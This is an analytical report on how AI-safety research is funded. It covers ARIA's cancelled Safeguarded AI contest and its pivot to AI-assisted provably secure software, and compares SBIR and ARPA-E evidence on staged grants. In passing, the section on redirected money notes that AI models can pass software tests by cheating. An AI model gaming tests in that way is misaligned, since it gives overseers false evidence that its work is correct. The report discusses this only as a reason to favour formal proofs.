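The last reason for making a single award was that the winner's four technical goals depended on one another. The goals were AI that writes world models, AI that reasons consistently about them, AI that verifies whether an action is safe, and control programs trained with the help of the other three. ARIA warned applicants not to tackle these separately or in sequence. A team training a control program needs a verifier, for example, and the verifier needs a world model. Splitting the £18 million by goal could have left four teams waiting for one another's work.

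These are reasonable arguments for funding one organisation, but they don't settle which research approach it should follow. ARIA said it did not know which approaches would work, and it encouraged applicants to list many and expect to drop most. So ARIA would have chosen only the winning organisation's leaders, who would then have managed the portfolio of approaches.

The plan also made the rest of the programme depend on the winner. ARIA expected the winner to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in the late summer of 2027. The application teams were to test the winner's work. A failure at the winning organisation could therefore have damaged otherwise sound projects, a concentration risk that isn't reflected in the size of the award alone.

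### A first stage that paid for plans

The contest opened on 2 April 2025, and teams had four weeks to submit a four-page proposal. ARIA would then pay up to five teams a total of £1 million for three and a half months of work by one or two people per team. These teams could meet at least twice with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was the programme's scientific director.

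This work went into an application for the main award. ARIA opened the second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), on 25 June and asked for applications of 30 to 50 pages by 1 October. Up to ten pages could cover the research, and up to 40 the organisation's legal form, board, security, finances and recruitment. Applicants also had to show that other funders had promised them at least £3.6 million if they won. ARIA planned to choose the winner by December, and the work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

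This gate could show whether a team was able to design a credible institution and persuade others to back it. It could show much less about whether the agenda would work, because the teams did not have to run any experiments, and even a brilliant plan for building world models is weak evidence that anyone can build them. In the staging arithmetic, the gate might therefore help ARIA pick a good team but give it almost no help in picking a good agenda.

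One technical question could have produced a more useful signal. ARIA asked applicants to propose a measure for each of the four goals, test existing tools against it, and predict how the scores would change over two years, given both the team's own work and general progress in AI. That comes close to asking what the £18 million would add. General progress in AI later ended the contest.

Anyone could enter the second stage, including teams that had not received money in the first. Teams that missed the April deadline could submit a short proposal until 17 August. If ARIA liked the proposal, they could meet the programme's staff, but they would not be paid. Open entry gave good teams a second chance if ARIA had overlooked them in the first stage. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody if it was not confident enough in any team.

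In June 2025 ARIA wrote that it had funded "a handful of teams" in the first stage. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, which archives the contest, gives the number as up to five. Neither source names the teams, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether ARIA turned down a strong plan.

### How the contest ended

Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November. He said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements of the last four or five had also exceeded expectations. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select no one. A dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the capabilities it would develop "to come online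 soon by default".

Dalrymple had not realized that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the application deadline. When the technology chief suggested stopping it right then, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

A review panel would have struggled to do this. ARIA had published four criteria for the main award: ability to do the research, a sound organisation, motivation and benefit to the UK. None of them covered whether ARIA still needed the work, so a panel that followed them could have given an excellent team £18 million for something that would soon be available elsewhere. Dalrymple and two senior colleagues could consider whether the work was still needed, and ARIA's few layers of management let them act on their conclusion at once.

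But the question came up almost by accident in a conversation, after applicants had done most of their work. ARIA could have scheduled a time to consider it. A funder running a contest this long in a fast-moving field might set a date halfway through, before the labor-intensive applications begin, to decide whether it still wants to make the award.

The evidence was also indirect. METR's chart showed how long a software task AI models could complete, which is somewhat relevant to whether they can write proofs and less relevant to whether they can model a power grid. One director's forecast may have been too thin a basis for closing a third of the programme's original structure, but ARIA's position is, in effect, that the agency is supposed to work this way. Dalrymple praised it for backing directors who change course before the evidence is complete. ARPA-E has much better data on whether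 directors deserve that trust.

### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the money into tooling to pay for a broader toolkit and faster delivery. The same forecast that made the machine-learning award look redundant made the tools look more valuable, since more capable AI can do more with them. Ammann argues that today's proof software was designed for people, whereas AI agents may soon write proofs several orders of magnitude larger. One idea is a shared database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents can build on one another's work without having to trust it. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools, since a proof has to cover every case, while a model can sometimes pass a set of software tests by cheating.

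ARIA next changed the applications area, letting existing projects finish but cancelling the second round of funding for physical systems such as energy and transport, and turning to cybersecurity. A first-round team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and built mathematical models of the process. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, a few teams with exceptional progress might get extensions.

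Dalrymple became a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann succeeded him as director. The teams already working on tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Ammann's May 2026 thesis reduced the three areas to two, tooling and applications. It left some practical problems open, including who would maintain the open-source code after 2027, which the machine-learning organisation was supposed to do.

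The cybersecurity call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026 and differed from the cancelled contest in almost every respect. ARIA wanted teams to use AI to build important software and prove key security properties of it. DARPA had shown in the 2010s that such proofs were possible for a few systems, including the flight controls of a helicopter, but their cost had kept them rare.

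| | Machine-learning contest, 2025 | Cybersecurity call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main budget | £18m | £20m |
| Planned winners | One | 3–6 building teams and one team of testers |
| Typical award | £18m | About £2.5–3.5m |
| Full proposal | 30–50 pages | At most 5 pages |
| From first call to start of main work | About nine months | About 15 weeks |
| Review | Planning stage, then technical milestones | Every eight weeks |

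Each building team (a "Blue Team") typically has two to four people. It spends six weeks writing and verifying a piece of software, then an independent "Red Team" spends a week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. A team that starts in September 2026 and continues to November 2027 can go through this cycle about eight times.

The Red Team matters because a proof covers only what is in the specification. If the specification leaves out a route of attack, the builders can prove their software correct and an attacker can still get in. Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 letter in SoTA Letters, that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains "genuinely hard". Paying outsiders to look for gaps in the specification also gives ARIA a much better early signal than a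 50-page plan would.

By November 2026 ARIA had chosen eight projects worth £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It lists no Red Team results for them yet. Teams that began on schedule on 1 September would have completed only one cycle by the end of October. The call remains open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the next round, *ARIA*, gives 31 October as the deadline. ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in any round.

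### What the first stage saved, and what applicants lost

The first stage cost ARIA at most £1 million, less than 6% of the main award. If ARIA had given a team the full £18 million in the spring of 2025, there would have been a new non-profit with staff, computing contracts and a two-year plan by the time Dalrymple changed his mind. Closing it would have been slower and more painful than never creating it, and ARIA would have lost whatever the team had already spent.

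The plans did not produce the saving, though. Dalrymple changed his mind because of new AI models, which he would have seen even if ARIA had spent nothing and waited. The £1 million meant that, if AI had progressed more slowly, ARIA could have chosen among several worked-out plans and started the research in January 2026. Without a first stage, it would only have started looking for a team then.

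This flexibility placed some of the burden on applicants. ARIA had paid each first-stage team for between 3.5 and 7 months of one person's time, and let them charge for legal advice on setting up an organisation. A team that entered later was not paid, even if it did as much work. Applicants also persuaded donors to pledge £3.6 million and researchers to promise to leave their jobs, and may find it hard to ask for such favours again.

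ARIA had warned the teams that it would make no award if none of them inspired enough confidence. A strong team could read that as a reason to work harder. ARIA had given no similar warning that it might stop wanting the work.

A funder could reduce this unfairness cheaply. ARIA could have promised £50,000 to every team with a complete, serious application if it cancelled for reasons unrelated to quality. Paying ten such teams would have cost £500,000, less than 3% of the award. A funder could also ask only finalists for promises of outside money. Such measures matter more in AI safety than in most fields, because few people are able to found a research organisation and the same few funders will need them again.

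### Whether the capabilities arrived anyway

For software, the evidence so far favours Dalrymple's forecast. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked off-the-shelf language models to write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove that each program met its specification. According to ARIA, the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Early in 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, as SoTA Letters reports.

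These were general-purpose models, as Dalrymple had predicted, doing work that used to take experts years. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA. The models still failed on more than half of the Verus tasks and nearly three-quarters of the Lean ones, so a specialised team might still have contributed. But if a team had started using the £18 million in January 2026 to develop AI for writing software proofs, it would have been competing with general-purpose models from its first months.

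But ARIA had wanted more than software proofs. The zlib proof gives a useful guarantee that people can state precisely without modelling anything outside the computer. A guarantee about a power grid also needs a model of weather, demand and ageing equipment. The software results support the forecast for safety verification, one of the four goals. They are much weaker evidence about world models or about training control programs for physical systems, and ARIA lost one chance to learn more about these when it cancelled the second applications round.

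ARIA also wanted a kind of organisation that AI companies would not automatically supply. Up to 40 of the 50 pages in an application concerned this non-profit, which would keep dangerous capabilities secure and decide in the public interest who could use them. The results with off-the-shelf models suggest that AI companies will produce some of the same capabilities without ARIA's money, but do not settle who should control those capabilities. By May 2026 ARIA had kept its governance research as part of the tooling area, but it had no plan for a single secure institution.

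The forecast weakened the case for such an institution. Guarding an algorithm closely achieves little if several companies are about to develop an equivalent. ARIA's argument for a single host depended on the winner having rare and dangerous capabilities. When Dalrymple stopped expecting them to be rare, he lost a reason for choosing a single host as well as a reason for the award's purpose.

How sure did he need to be? Suppose an £18 million award has a 10% chance of a result worth £1 billion, and let *d* be the probability that others will produce the same result in time without it. The award's expected value is then

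(1 − *d*) × £100 million − £18 million

which stays positive until *d* reaches 82%. If the result is worth only £300 million, the limit is 40%. A good alternative lowers it further: if spending the £18 million on tools would bring benefits worth £36 million, ARIA should switch once *d* passes 64%, even with the £1 billion prize. Dalrymple gave no figure for *d* in the interview. The formula is also kind to the original award, since a problem that defeats the AI companies would probably defeat an £18 million team using adapted versions of their models.

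### A changed world or a failed agenda

ARIA dropped the machine-learning agenda before the research began because it expected others to succeed at part of it. ARIA never tested the agenda, so other funders should not count the cancellation as evidence against safety through proof. If anything, results since then make software verification look more promising than it did in 2024.

The broader plan for gatekeepers, which relied on powerful AI being hard to get except through a controlled channel, has suffered a more serious setback. ARIA now says that progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both changes reduce the good the proofs could do, though they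 don't make the proofs less valid. They also affect any other agenda that depends on developers or governments restricting access to powerful AI.

A funder should respond differently to each of these reasons for stopping. If experiments had shown that AI could not write adequate world models, ARIA would have had grounds to cut its theory and applications work too, because that work also assumed AI could write them. When ARIA instead learned that others would probably build one component, it had grounds to stop funding that component and spend more on whatever complemented it. If the route to impact is lost, the technology may still work well, and the funder has to ask what else it could be used for.

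ARIA's answer was to protect software from attackers who use AI. This changed the programme's purpose from controlling powerful AI to living with its spread, although the containment of AI agents keeps some of the original aim. Dalrymple defends the change by arguing that the world may change sooner than he had thought, and that software gives quick feedback. A sceptic might reply that a programme can continue despite almost any bad news if its director is free to choose a new goal, and that ARIA should have made the cybersecurity work compete for money with unrelated ideas. The £20 million call brought in new applicants, but they competed with one another within the same paradigm.

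ARIA ended the old contest because of a forecast that also applies to the new work. If general-purpose AI can already help to verify zlib, people using its successors may soon verify many of the programs on ARIA's list without a grant. Eight-week cycles give ARIA frequent chances to choose harder targets, such as software that interacts with hardware or physical equipment. They reduce the risk that a team spends two years on a task that becomes easy after six months, but they also favour work that can show some progress in six weeks. The slower bets are the theory projects, and ARIA has left most of their contracts running.

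## First-stage and second-stage grants to small US firms

ARIA ran its contest once and then cancelled it, so nobody can say what the first-stage teams would have achieved without the grant or with a larger one. Much better evidence on staged grants comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that Congress authorised in 1982. SBIR has funded thousands of small technology firms in two stages, and economists have compared the winners with firms that narrowly lost.

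### Two phases and a ranked list

A firm with fewer than 500 employees first competes for a Phase 1 grant, which pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. A winner can then apply for a Phase 2 grant, which funds a larger demonstration over two years. In 2013, the Department of Energy paid up to $150,000 for Phase 1 and up to $1 million for Phase 2, according to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a 2019 report for the department by Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University. The amounts have risen since, and NASA now pays up to $225,000 for Phase 1 and up to $1,275,000 for Phase 2, Military & Aerospace Electronics reports.

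The department's officials set competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. On average, 11 firms apply to each and one or two win. Outside experts review each application for its scientific approach, the applicant's ability to do the work cost-effectively, and its commercial promise. Officials then rank the applicants, using the reviews and their own judgement, and send the list to a separate office that decides how many to fund. They don't know where the cut-off will fall when they rank the firms.

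### What the first grant did

Because of that ignorance, Howell had something close to an experiment. A firm ranked just above the cut-off should be much like one ranked just below it, so if the winner does better afterwards, the grant is the likely reason. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) makes this comparison, known as a regression discontinuity design, for firms that had not already won a grant from the same offices. The rankings cover 5,021 applications in 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013.

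Winning a Phase 1 grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), a draft, reports that the chance rose from 10% to 19%, with more than two-thirds of the effect appearing within two years. The published estimate is also an increase of nine percentage points, according to the National Academies' 2020 review, *The Impact of the DOE SBIR/STTR Programs*.

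The other estimates are less settled. In the draft, the share of firms with any revenue rises from 52% to 63%, while the National Academies describe the published result as a doubling of the likelihood of having revenue. For patents weighted by how often later patents cite them, the National Academies give an increase of at least 30%, and Howell's 2019 report gives about 250%. The grants clearly helped, but the patent estimates differ too much to use in a budget.

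A $150,000 award matters a lot even to investors who deal in millions, and Howell tested whether this is because it shows that government experts think well of the firm. Once she had allowed for whether firms won, those ranked higher did no better than those ranked lower, so investors would have had no good reason to treat the award as a mark of quality. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed.

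She concluded that the firms used the money to show that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy firm, won its first grant from the department in May 2011 for modelling and prototype tests. In November it raised $1.6 million from investors, which its chief executive credited to the proof-of-concept work. Certification may matter more elsewhere. In *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, Levratto and Quignon (2021) found that European proof-of-concept grants also helped firms to borrow, and interpreted this as a signal to lenders about the project's quality.

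Officials ranked only the applications they considered fundable, so the process may still have removed hopeless ones, but the rankings of the rest were useless. This is an argument for Krakovna's lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter, or for funding more of those proposals with smaller grants.

### What the second grant did not do

Howell found no measurable effect of Phase 2 grants on venture capital, revenue or employment. They did increase patents, but only about a tenth as much per dollar as Phase 1 grants. According to her 2019 report, a $150,000 Phase 1 grant added about 30 citation-weighted patents, while a $1 million Phase 2 grant added about 20.

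The evidence on Phase 2 is weaker because each competition had too few applicants for Howell to compare firms just above and below the cut-off. She instead compared all winners with all losers, which should overstate the grant's benefit if the winners were better firms to begin with. This comparison would probably have revealed a large benefit, but her estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

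But the firms that applied for Phase 2 were not representative of Phase 1 winners. Almost 40% of winners never applied, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital, Howell writes in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. She blames the eligibility rules, under which a firm could not change its business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. Many of the most promising firms had therefore dropped out before the department chose whom to fund in Phase 2. ARIA, by contrast, required applicants to bring pledges of outside money.

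Howell recommends moving money from Phase 2 to fund more Phase 1 grants, especially for young firms that have not won before. A Phase 1 grant raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 14 percentage points for firms under ten years old and 5 points for older ones. If each grant raises that chance by nine points, the six or seven Phase 1 grants that $1 million would buy should lead to about 0.6 more firms with venture capital. In a small expansion, at least, the new winners would come from just below the old cut-off, where her estimate applies best. The department has instead favoured Phase 2, which received about three-quarters of the roughly $2.45 billion in awards that the National Academies count since 2000, including those of a sister programme.

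These results measure what each payment added within a staged system, where the first payment came with the chance of a second. They don't compare staged with unstaged funding, because no agency gave a random group of firms $1.15 million at the start.

### Open calls at the US Air Force

In its SBIR competitions, the Air Force traditionally specified the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open calls, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of award. Evaluators scored applications for both in the same way, on technology, team and commercial potential, and the available budget determined the cut-off score.

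The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023 and estimated how much winning a first-phase award changed the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Open award (about $50,000, three months) | Specified-technology award (about $150,000, nine months) |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside SBIR | Up 11 points | No significant effect |
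| Later venture capital | Up 12 points | No significant effect |
| Any later patent | Up 9 points | Slight fall, weak evidence |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Rise, weak evidence |

The open awards did better with a third of the money, although the margins of error are wide. The specified awards seem mainly to have helped firms win more awards of the same kind. Policymakers call firms that depend on such grants "SBIR mills".

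The cut-off makes winners and losers comparable within each type of call, but applicants to open calls still differed from other applicants. They were somewhat smaller, more often based in places like Silicon Valley, and less likely to have held a defence contract. Nearly 10% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of other applicants. The weapons start-up Anduril won its first US government contract through an open call in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

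Howell and colleagues therefore checked whether the open calls had simply attracted better firms. The results barely changed when they controlled for firms' age, size and type of technology. Among 507 firms that had tried the conventional programme before applying to the open one, an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, more loosely worded topics led to more patents. Hidden differences between applicants probably don't explain the whole gap in contracts and venture capital, but they could explain up to half of it under the researchers' most cautious assumptions.

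Their explanation is that firms knew about useful technologies that the Air Force did not. An open call let a firm adapt something it was already developing for private customers, then tell investors that a very large buyer was interested. Safety funders have the same gap in their knowledge, and ARIA's call prescribed four technical goals, which left no room for a team that thought the gatekeeper was the wrong thing to build. But the Air Force can buy what it funds, while a charity that pays for research on deception in AI systems cannot offer a $5 million contract to use it. An open safety call might therefore bring in unfamiliar ideas without attracting the investment that followed in the Air Force's case.

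The Energy Department also specified topics for its competitions, and its first-stage grants still worked well. The researchers note that its topics were broader than the Air Force's, and that about half of its 2019 winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

### The price of a promise not to stop

A funder that pays in stages must be willing to stop. Knowing that one bad result could end their work, some researchers may stay away or propose something safer. In Gustavo Manso's theory of rewards for exploration, tolerating early failure is part of the remedy. This seems to imply that the most radical research needs the most patient funder, but the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf argue nearly the opposite.

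*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. Funding it outright loses $1 million on average. But an investor might first be able to run an experiment with a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, while bad news would mean certain failure. After good news, the investor can expect $100 million for $11 million, a gain of $89 million. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $8.9 million, so the experiment is worth running if it costs less than that.

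An investor who has promised to continue after bad news gets none of this benefit. The promise costs $11 million nine times out of ten, or $9.9 million on average, which makes the start-up a bad investment again. *Innovation Policies* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf) shows that investors charge for such tolerance by taking a larger share of the company, and that this charge rises with how radical the project is. Tolerant investors end up choosing less radical projects, and only investors willing to stop can start the most radical ones. If every investor promises patience to attract entrepreneurs, the most radical projects may get no money. A charity takes no shares in return for its patience, so it is left with less money to try other agendas.

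Being ready to stop can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the same start-up runs a $2 million experiment, but good news would raise its chance of success to 20% and bad news would leave it at 0.5%.

- If the funder stops after bad news, the project is worth 0.1 × ($200m − $11m) − $2m = $16.9 million.
- If it always continues, bad news leads it to spend $11 million on a prospect worth $5 million, and the project is worth $16.9m − 0.9 × $6m = $11.5 million.

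The promise costs $5.4 million per project, which is 32% of $16.9 million. The funder would do better to make the promise if its reputation for stopping drives away more than about a third of such teams and no equally good teams replace them. In the original example, a promise could not be justified however many teams were driven away, because a funder that has to finish the project loses money on it.

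A funder with many good applicants can therefore be very selective. But few people can lead a new AI safety agenda, so each one who decides not to apply is harder to replace.

The calculation also assumes that the experiment's result helps predict eventual success. If it doesn't, the project in the second example still has a 2.45% chance of success after a bad result, and continuing it is worth $13.5 million. Stopping after bad results would then lose that value nine times out of ten and also deter applicants. Under the earlier formula for the value of an early signal, such a gate has no value even if it deters no one. A safety funder without a trustworthy test should let a grant run to an agreed date and keep the right to stop it early when the evidence is hard to dispute, such as when an assumption has been disproved.

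Teams also face the risk that a funder will run out of money between stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that this can end a project even after a successful experiment, and that investors who expect it may not fund the experiment at all. Corbeels (2026) reports in *SBA Innovation Office Faces June 2026 Budget Hearing* that SBIR lapsed for six months, halting $1.2 billion in awards at the National Institutes of Health. Congress renewed the program in March 2026. A safety funder can set aside the second-stage money before it makes the first grants.

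### Without venture capitalists

Small first grants work in SBIR partly because venture capitalists are ready to pay for the next stage. They examine the prototype, risk their clients' money, and take over funding many of the best firms from the government. Even at one successful venture capital firm that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, the partners' initial scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the investments turned out, but a start-up can try hundreds of such firms.

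Most safety agendas have nothing to sell, so a team with promising first results on debate, or on the theory of how networks learn, will usually have to go back to its first funder or to one of very few others. Howell's advice to move money out of the second stage therefore does not apply to safety funders. If a safety funder made only small first grants, many good agendas would stop after nine months. The funder would need to pay for the later stage itself and find reviewers with no stake in its first decision.

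Some safety work, such as software verification and tools that make AI systems more reliable, has customers. A funder could leave the later stages of that work to investors and save its money for agendas they will not fund. But it should not treat investment as evidence of safety, since investors will fund work that improves only reliability.

Howell also measured outcomes for firms, whereas a safety funder mainly wants knowledge. She could not tie a firm's patents to the research the grant paid for. The National Academies add that comparing firms misses what other people learn from the work, which is a large part of the case for public funding. A team that shows convincingly that an approach cannot work may save other teams from trying it, but it would count as a failure in a study like Howell's.

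Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan avoided this problem by tracking technologies. They matched the subjects of the Energy Department's competitions to classes of patents, then counted new patents by anyone in each class. Because some states automatically top up federal awards, they could compare fields that received the same federal money but different totals for reasons unrelated to project quality. In an overview, Cohen et al. (2026) describe the evidence on the department's programme as showing both direct results and wider spillovers.

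A safety funder could copy the approach by recording whether other groups use, extend or refute the work it funds. A refutation should count in a grant's favour when it settles a question. The records would take years to become useful, and they would still measure influence among researchers, who may all share the same mistake.

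## Project selection by programme directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, an agency within the Energy Department, lets its programme directors, who usually serve for three years, overrule outside reviewers. The agency is betting that it matters a great deal who chooses among fundable proposals. A funder might doubt this, because the department's rankings of SBIR applicants did not predict which firms would succeed. ARPA-E has put $4.21 billion into more than 1,700 projects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026).

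### Scores that directors can ignore

ARPA-E's 2010 BEEST programme sought batteries for electric cars at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants to the agency usually start with a short concept paper. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), up to 2015 the agency encouraged 19% of these applicants to write a full proposal and chose 24% of the full proposals, so about one applicant in twenty was selected.

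About three outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on potential impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can answer the reviewers' comments. The programme director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

DARPA's programme managers have at least as much freedom as ARPA-E's programme directors, and they can choose projects without outside reviews. Azoulay and colleagues explain that ARPA-E asks for reviews because clean energy is politically more vulnerable than defence. Because ARPA-E has these reviews, researchers can see what the reviewers thought of each proposal and what the director decided.

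Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used these records to work out what a panel would have funded. They took 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, excluding programmes in which several directors chose together. They assumed that a panel would fund as many proposals as the director did, choosing those with the highest average scores. In BEEST, that meant nine of 74. They called a project "promoted" if the director funded it and the panel would not have.

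By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had completed 165 of these projects, worth $393 million, and 55% were promoted. That share would be 52% if the panel ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47% if it ranked them by their highest. 27% of the projects would have qualified under all three rankings, and 28% under none.

Directors gave the scores some weight. The agency turned down 69% of full proposals, so a director choosing by lottery would have promoted about 69% of the projects, and one following the average scores would have promoted none. The actual share was 55%, much closer to the lottery result. It ranged from about 30% in one programme to 91% in another.

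The National Academies' assessment gives a similar overall figure of 49%, but this is not independent confirmation, because Goldstein and Kearney also did that analysis, as the committee's consultants.

### Champions and detractors

An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if directors had simply followed the ranking. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about more. A proposal scoring 2, 3.5 and 5 has the same average as one scoring 3, 3.5 and 4, but Goldstein and Kearney estimate that it was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected.

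That preference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis excludes proposals with fewer than three reviews. A narrower pattern becomes stronger: directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, even when another reviewer gave a low score.

Reviewers' scores for merit and impact predicted the directors' choices, while those for qualifications and management hardly did. This suggests that directors were mostly betting on ideas. Reviewers' written comments mattered less than one might expect, but if one reviewer in three called a proposal "creative", its chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points, even compared with proposals that had the same average score. The words "innovative", "novel" and "risky" had no clear effect of this kind.

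In a randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), which the National Academies cite, evaluators gave lower marks to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Word counts give some evidence that panels don't penalise bold proposals, because reviewers who called a proposal risky or innovative also tended to score it higher, but the experiment is stronger evidence.

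Directors may also have passed over high-scoring proposals to get a better mix of projects. BEEST's grants covered new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. The typical reviewer read only six proposals, so could not know if a programme already had four similar ones, whereas a director sees all the proposals and can turn down a fifth. Directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted this kind of variety, but the records don't show how often it determined which proposals they funded.

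### Whether the promoted projects did worse

If reviewers' scores predicted results well and directors promoted projects only out of personal preference, the promoted projects should have produced less than other funded projects. The table compares the two groups within the same programme, controlling for award size and type of organisation. "Market engagement" means at least one of several commercial steps, such as raising private money, forming a company or selling a product.

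| Result by the end of the study | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | ±15 points |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | ±23 points |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3.1 points higher | ±17 points |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | ±14 points |
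| All three | 8% | 1.6 points lower | ±15 points |

The differences are small and go both ways, and Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion brought in riskier ideas without worsening short-term results. But the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a substantial gain or loss. Projects that fell below the line because of one very low score seemed to do worse, with a 14-point lower chance of a patent application. That was one of two significant differences in 15 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce at the significance threshold they used.

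Even if the projects that directors promoted did exactly as well as the rest, that would not show that directors choose well. If scores don't predict results, as in Howell's study, projects promoted at random would do just as well. Showing that directors have skill would require knowing what became of the high-scoring proposals they turned down, and ARPA-E has no results for those.

The outcomes are also poor measures of what the agency wants. The oldest projects had started only six years before the study ended, while a new energy technology can take decades to spread. Directors who take bigger risks should produce more complete failures and more huge successes, but an average of early patents would not show either. The results are therefore best read as showing no visible harm from ignoring the scores. That is still useful to a funder, because fear of harm is a common reason for insisting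 on a panel.

### How directors used the power to stop

At the quarterly reviews, directors rate each project green, yellow or red. Red means the team has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The National Academies found that 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, yet ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. A red project had a 66% chance of still being red the next quarter, a 29% chance of moving to yellow and a 5% chance of moving to green. No rule required a director to end a project after two red quarters, so a project could get time to catch up if, for example, its lead scientist was sick.

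The agency usually gave projects more money and time than it had promised. On average it added $0.2 million to the budget, on awards averaging $2.3 million, and half a year to the schedule. Ending 25 projects of average size could have saved at most 6% of the money, even if those teams had spent nothing, and the additions to other budgets cost more than that. The option to stop projects has therefore saved ARPA-E little money directly. Its value probably lies more in how teams behave when they know the director can end their project.

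In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that directors often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management limits the risk of a daring portfolio. Directors may well have cut the weaker projects, but a cut can also reduce output by itself, since a team that loses its last six months may never write up its work. The cuts were not random, so the data fit both explanations.

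Milestones also changed in at least 45% of projects. According to the National Academies, staff asked what a team had learned as well as whether it had hit its targets, then dropped targets that had proved impossible and raised ones that had proved too easy. Revising targets in this way partly solves the problem that teams facing a stage gate propose easy ones, provided the director knows the science well enough to recognise them.

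The person who stops a project is often not the one who chose it. Because terms are short, 70% of projects had at least one change of director, and the committee found no link between these changes and project outcomes. A successor has less pride invested in a failing project. But short terms weaken accountability. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a director has usually left before anyone can judge the programme, and that its failure need not affect their next job.

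### What became of the start-ups

In a longer follow-up, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that won awards in 2010 with 1,262 other young clean-technology firms. After allowing for each firm's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, they found that the winners later patented at about twice the rate of similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times.

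Business results were less impressive. About 52% of the winners raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of clean-technology start-ups without an award, but the gap was within the margin of error after the same adjustments. The winners also did not clearly differ in how often they survived to 2019, went public or were acquired. With only 25 firms, the data do not rule out a large effect, as the estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount that similar firms raised.

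Winners did much better than rejected applicants, who raised about a tenth as much venture capital as comparable firms that had not applied. The awards may have rescued companies with unusually difficult technologies, or directors may have been able to tell which companies were weak. The rejected firms in the sample had also agreed to appear on a public list meant to help them find partners, so they may have been the ones most in need of money.

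Comparisons with firms that never applied can mislead badly. In the same data, winners of the department's SBIR grants patented at about half the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. But Howell compared winners with near-winners and found that those grants increased patenting. The doubling of patenting reported for ARPA-E comes from a careful comparison that has the same weakness. ARPA-E's directors can also encourage teams to file patents, a measure the agency favours.

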